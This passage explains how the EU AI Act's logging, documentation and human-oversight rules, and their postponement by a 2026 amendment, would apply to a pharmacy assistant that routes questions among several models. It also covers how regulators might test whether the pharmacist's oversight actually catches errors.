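The European Union's AI Act will require some record-keeping and oversight for *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The pharmacy would first have to establish whether its assistant is high-risk.

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article does not specifically require a record of which component answered. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a regulator could argue that adequate traceability requires the component's name, but the text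 does not settle the question. According to a summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
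- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

An arbiter makes several of these duties harder. A pharmacist can hardly understand the assistant's limits without knowing which model answers which questions. The stop button has to stop the whole system, because if only a faulty model is removed, the router will send that model's requests to another one, which may be worse.

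None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The amendment doesn't specify whether replacing a model in a router's pool counts as a significant change, which may matter a lot for products that replace their models every few months.

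Neither article contains a rule specifically for arbiters. The amendment's new list of AI system types defines what the bodies that certify high-risk systems may assess. It includes generative and agentic AI but has no entry for routers, selectors or fusers. The nearest provision is in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, on technical documentation. Developers must explain how software components "build on or feed into each other", describe how they used other companies' pre-trained systems, and include signed test reports. A developer could hardly meet the first requirement without describing the arbiter, but an overseer couldn't tell from that description how often the arbiter chooses badly.

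Regulators will also have to decide how to test whether human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers options from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist could confirm that the pharmacy has a log, a stop button and a pharmacist who reviews answers. But Manheim and Homewood warn that a person who merely approves a predetermined decision provides only "a veneer of human oversight". In an experiment, testers could slip 20 known errors into the answers the pharmacist reviews. If she found 12, she would probably be missing about 40% of the real errors she reads, and more if the real ones were harder to spot.
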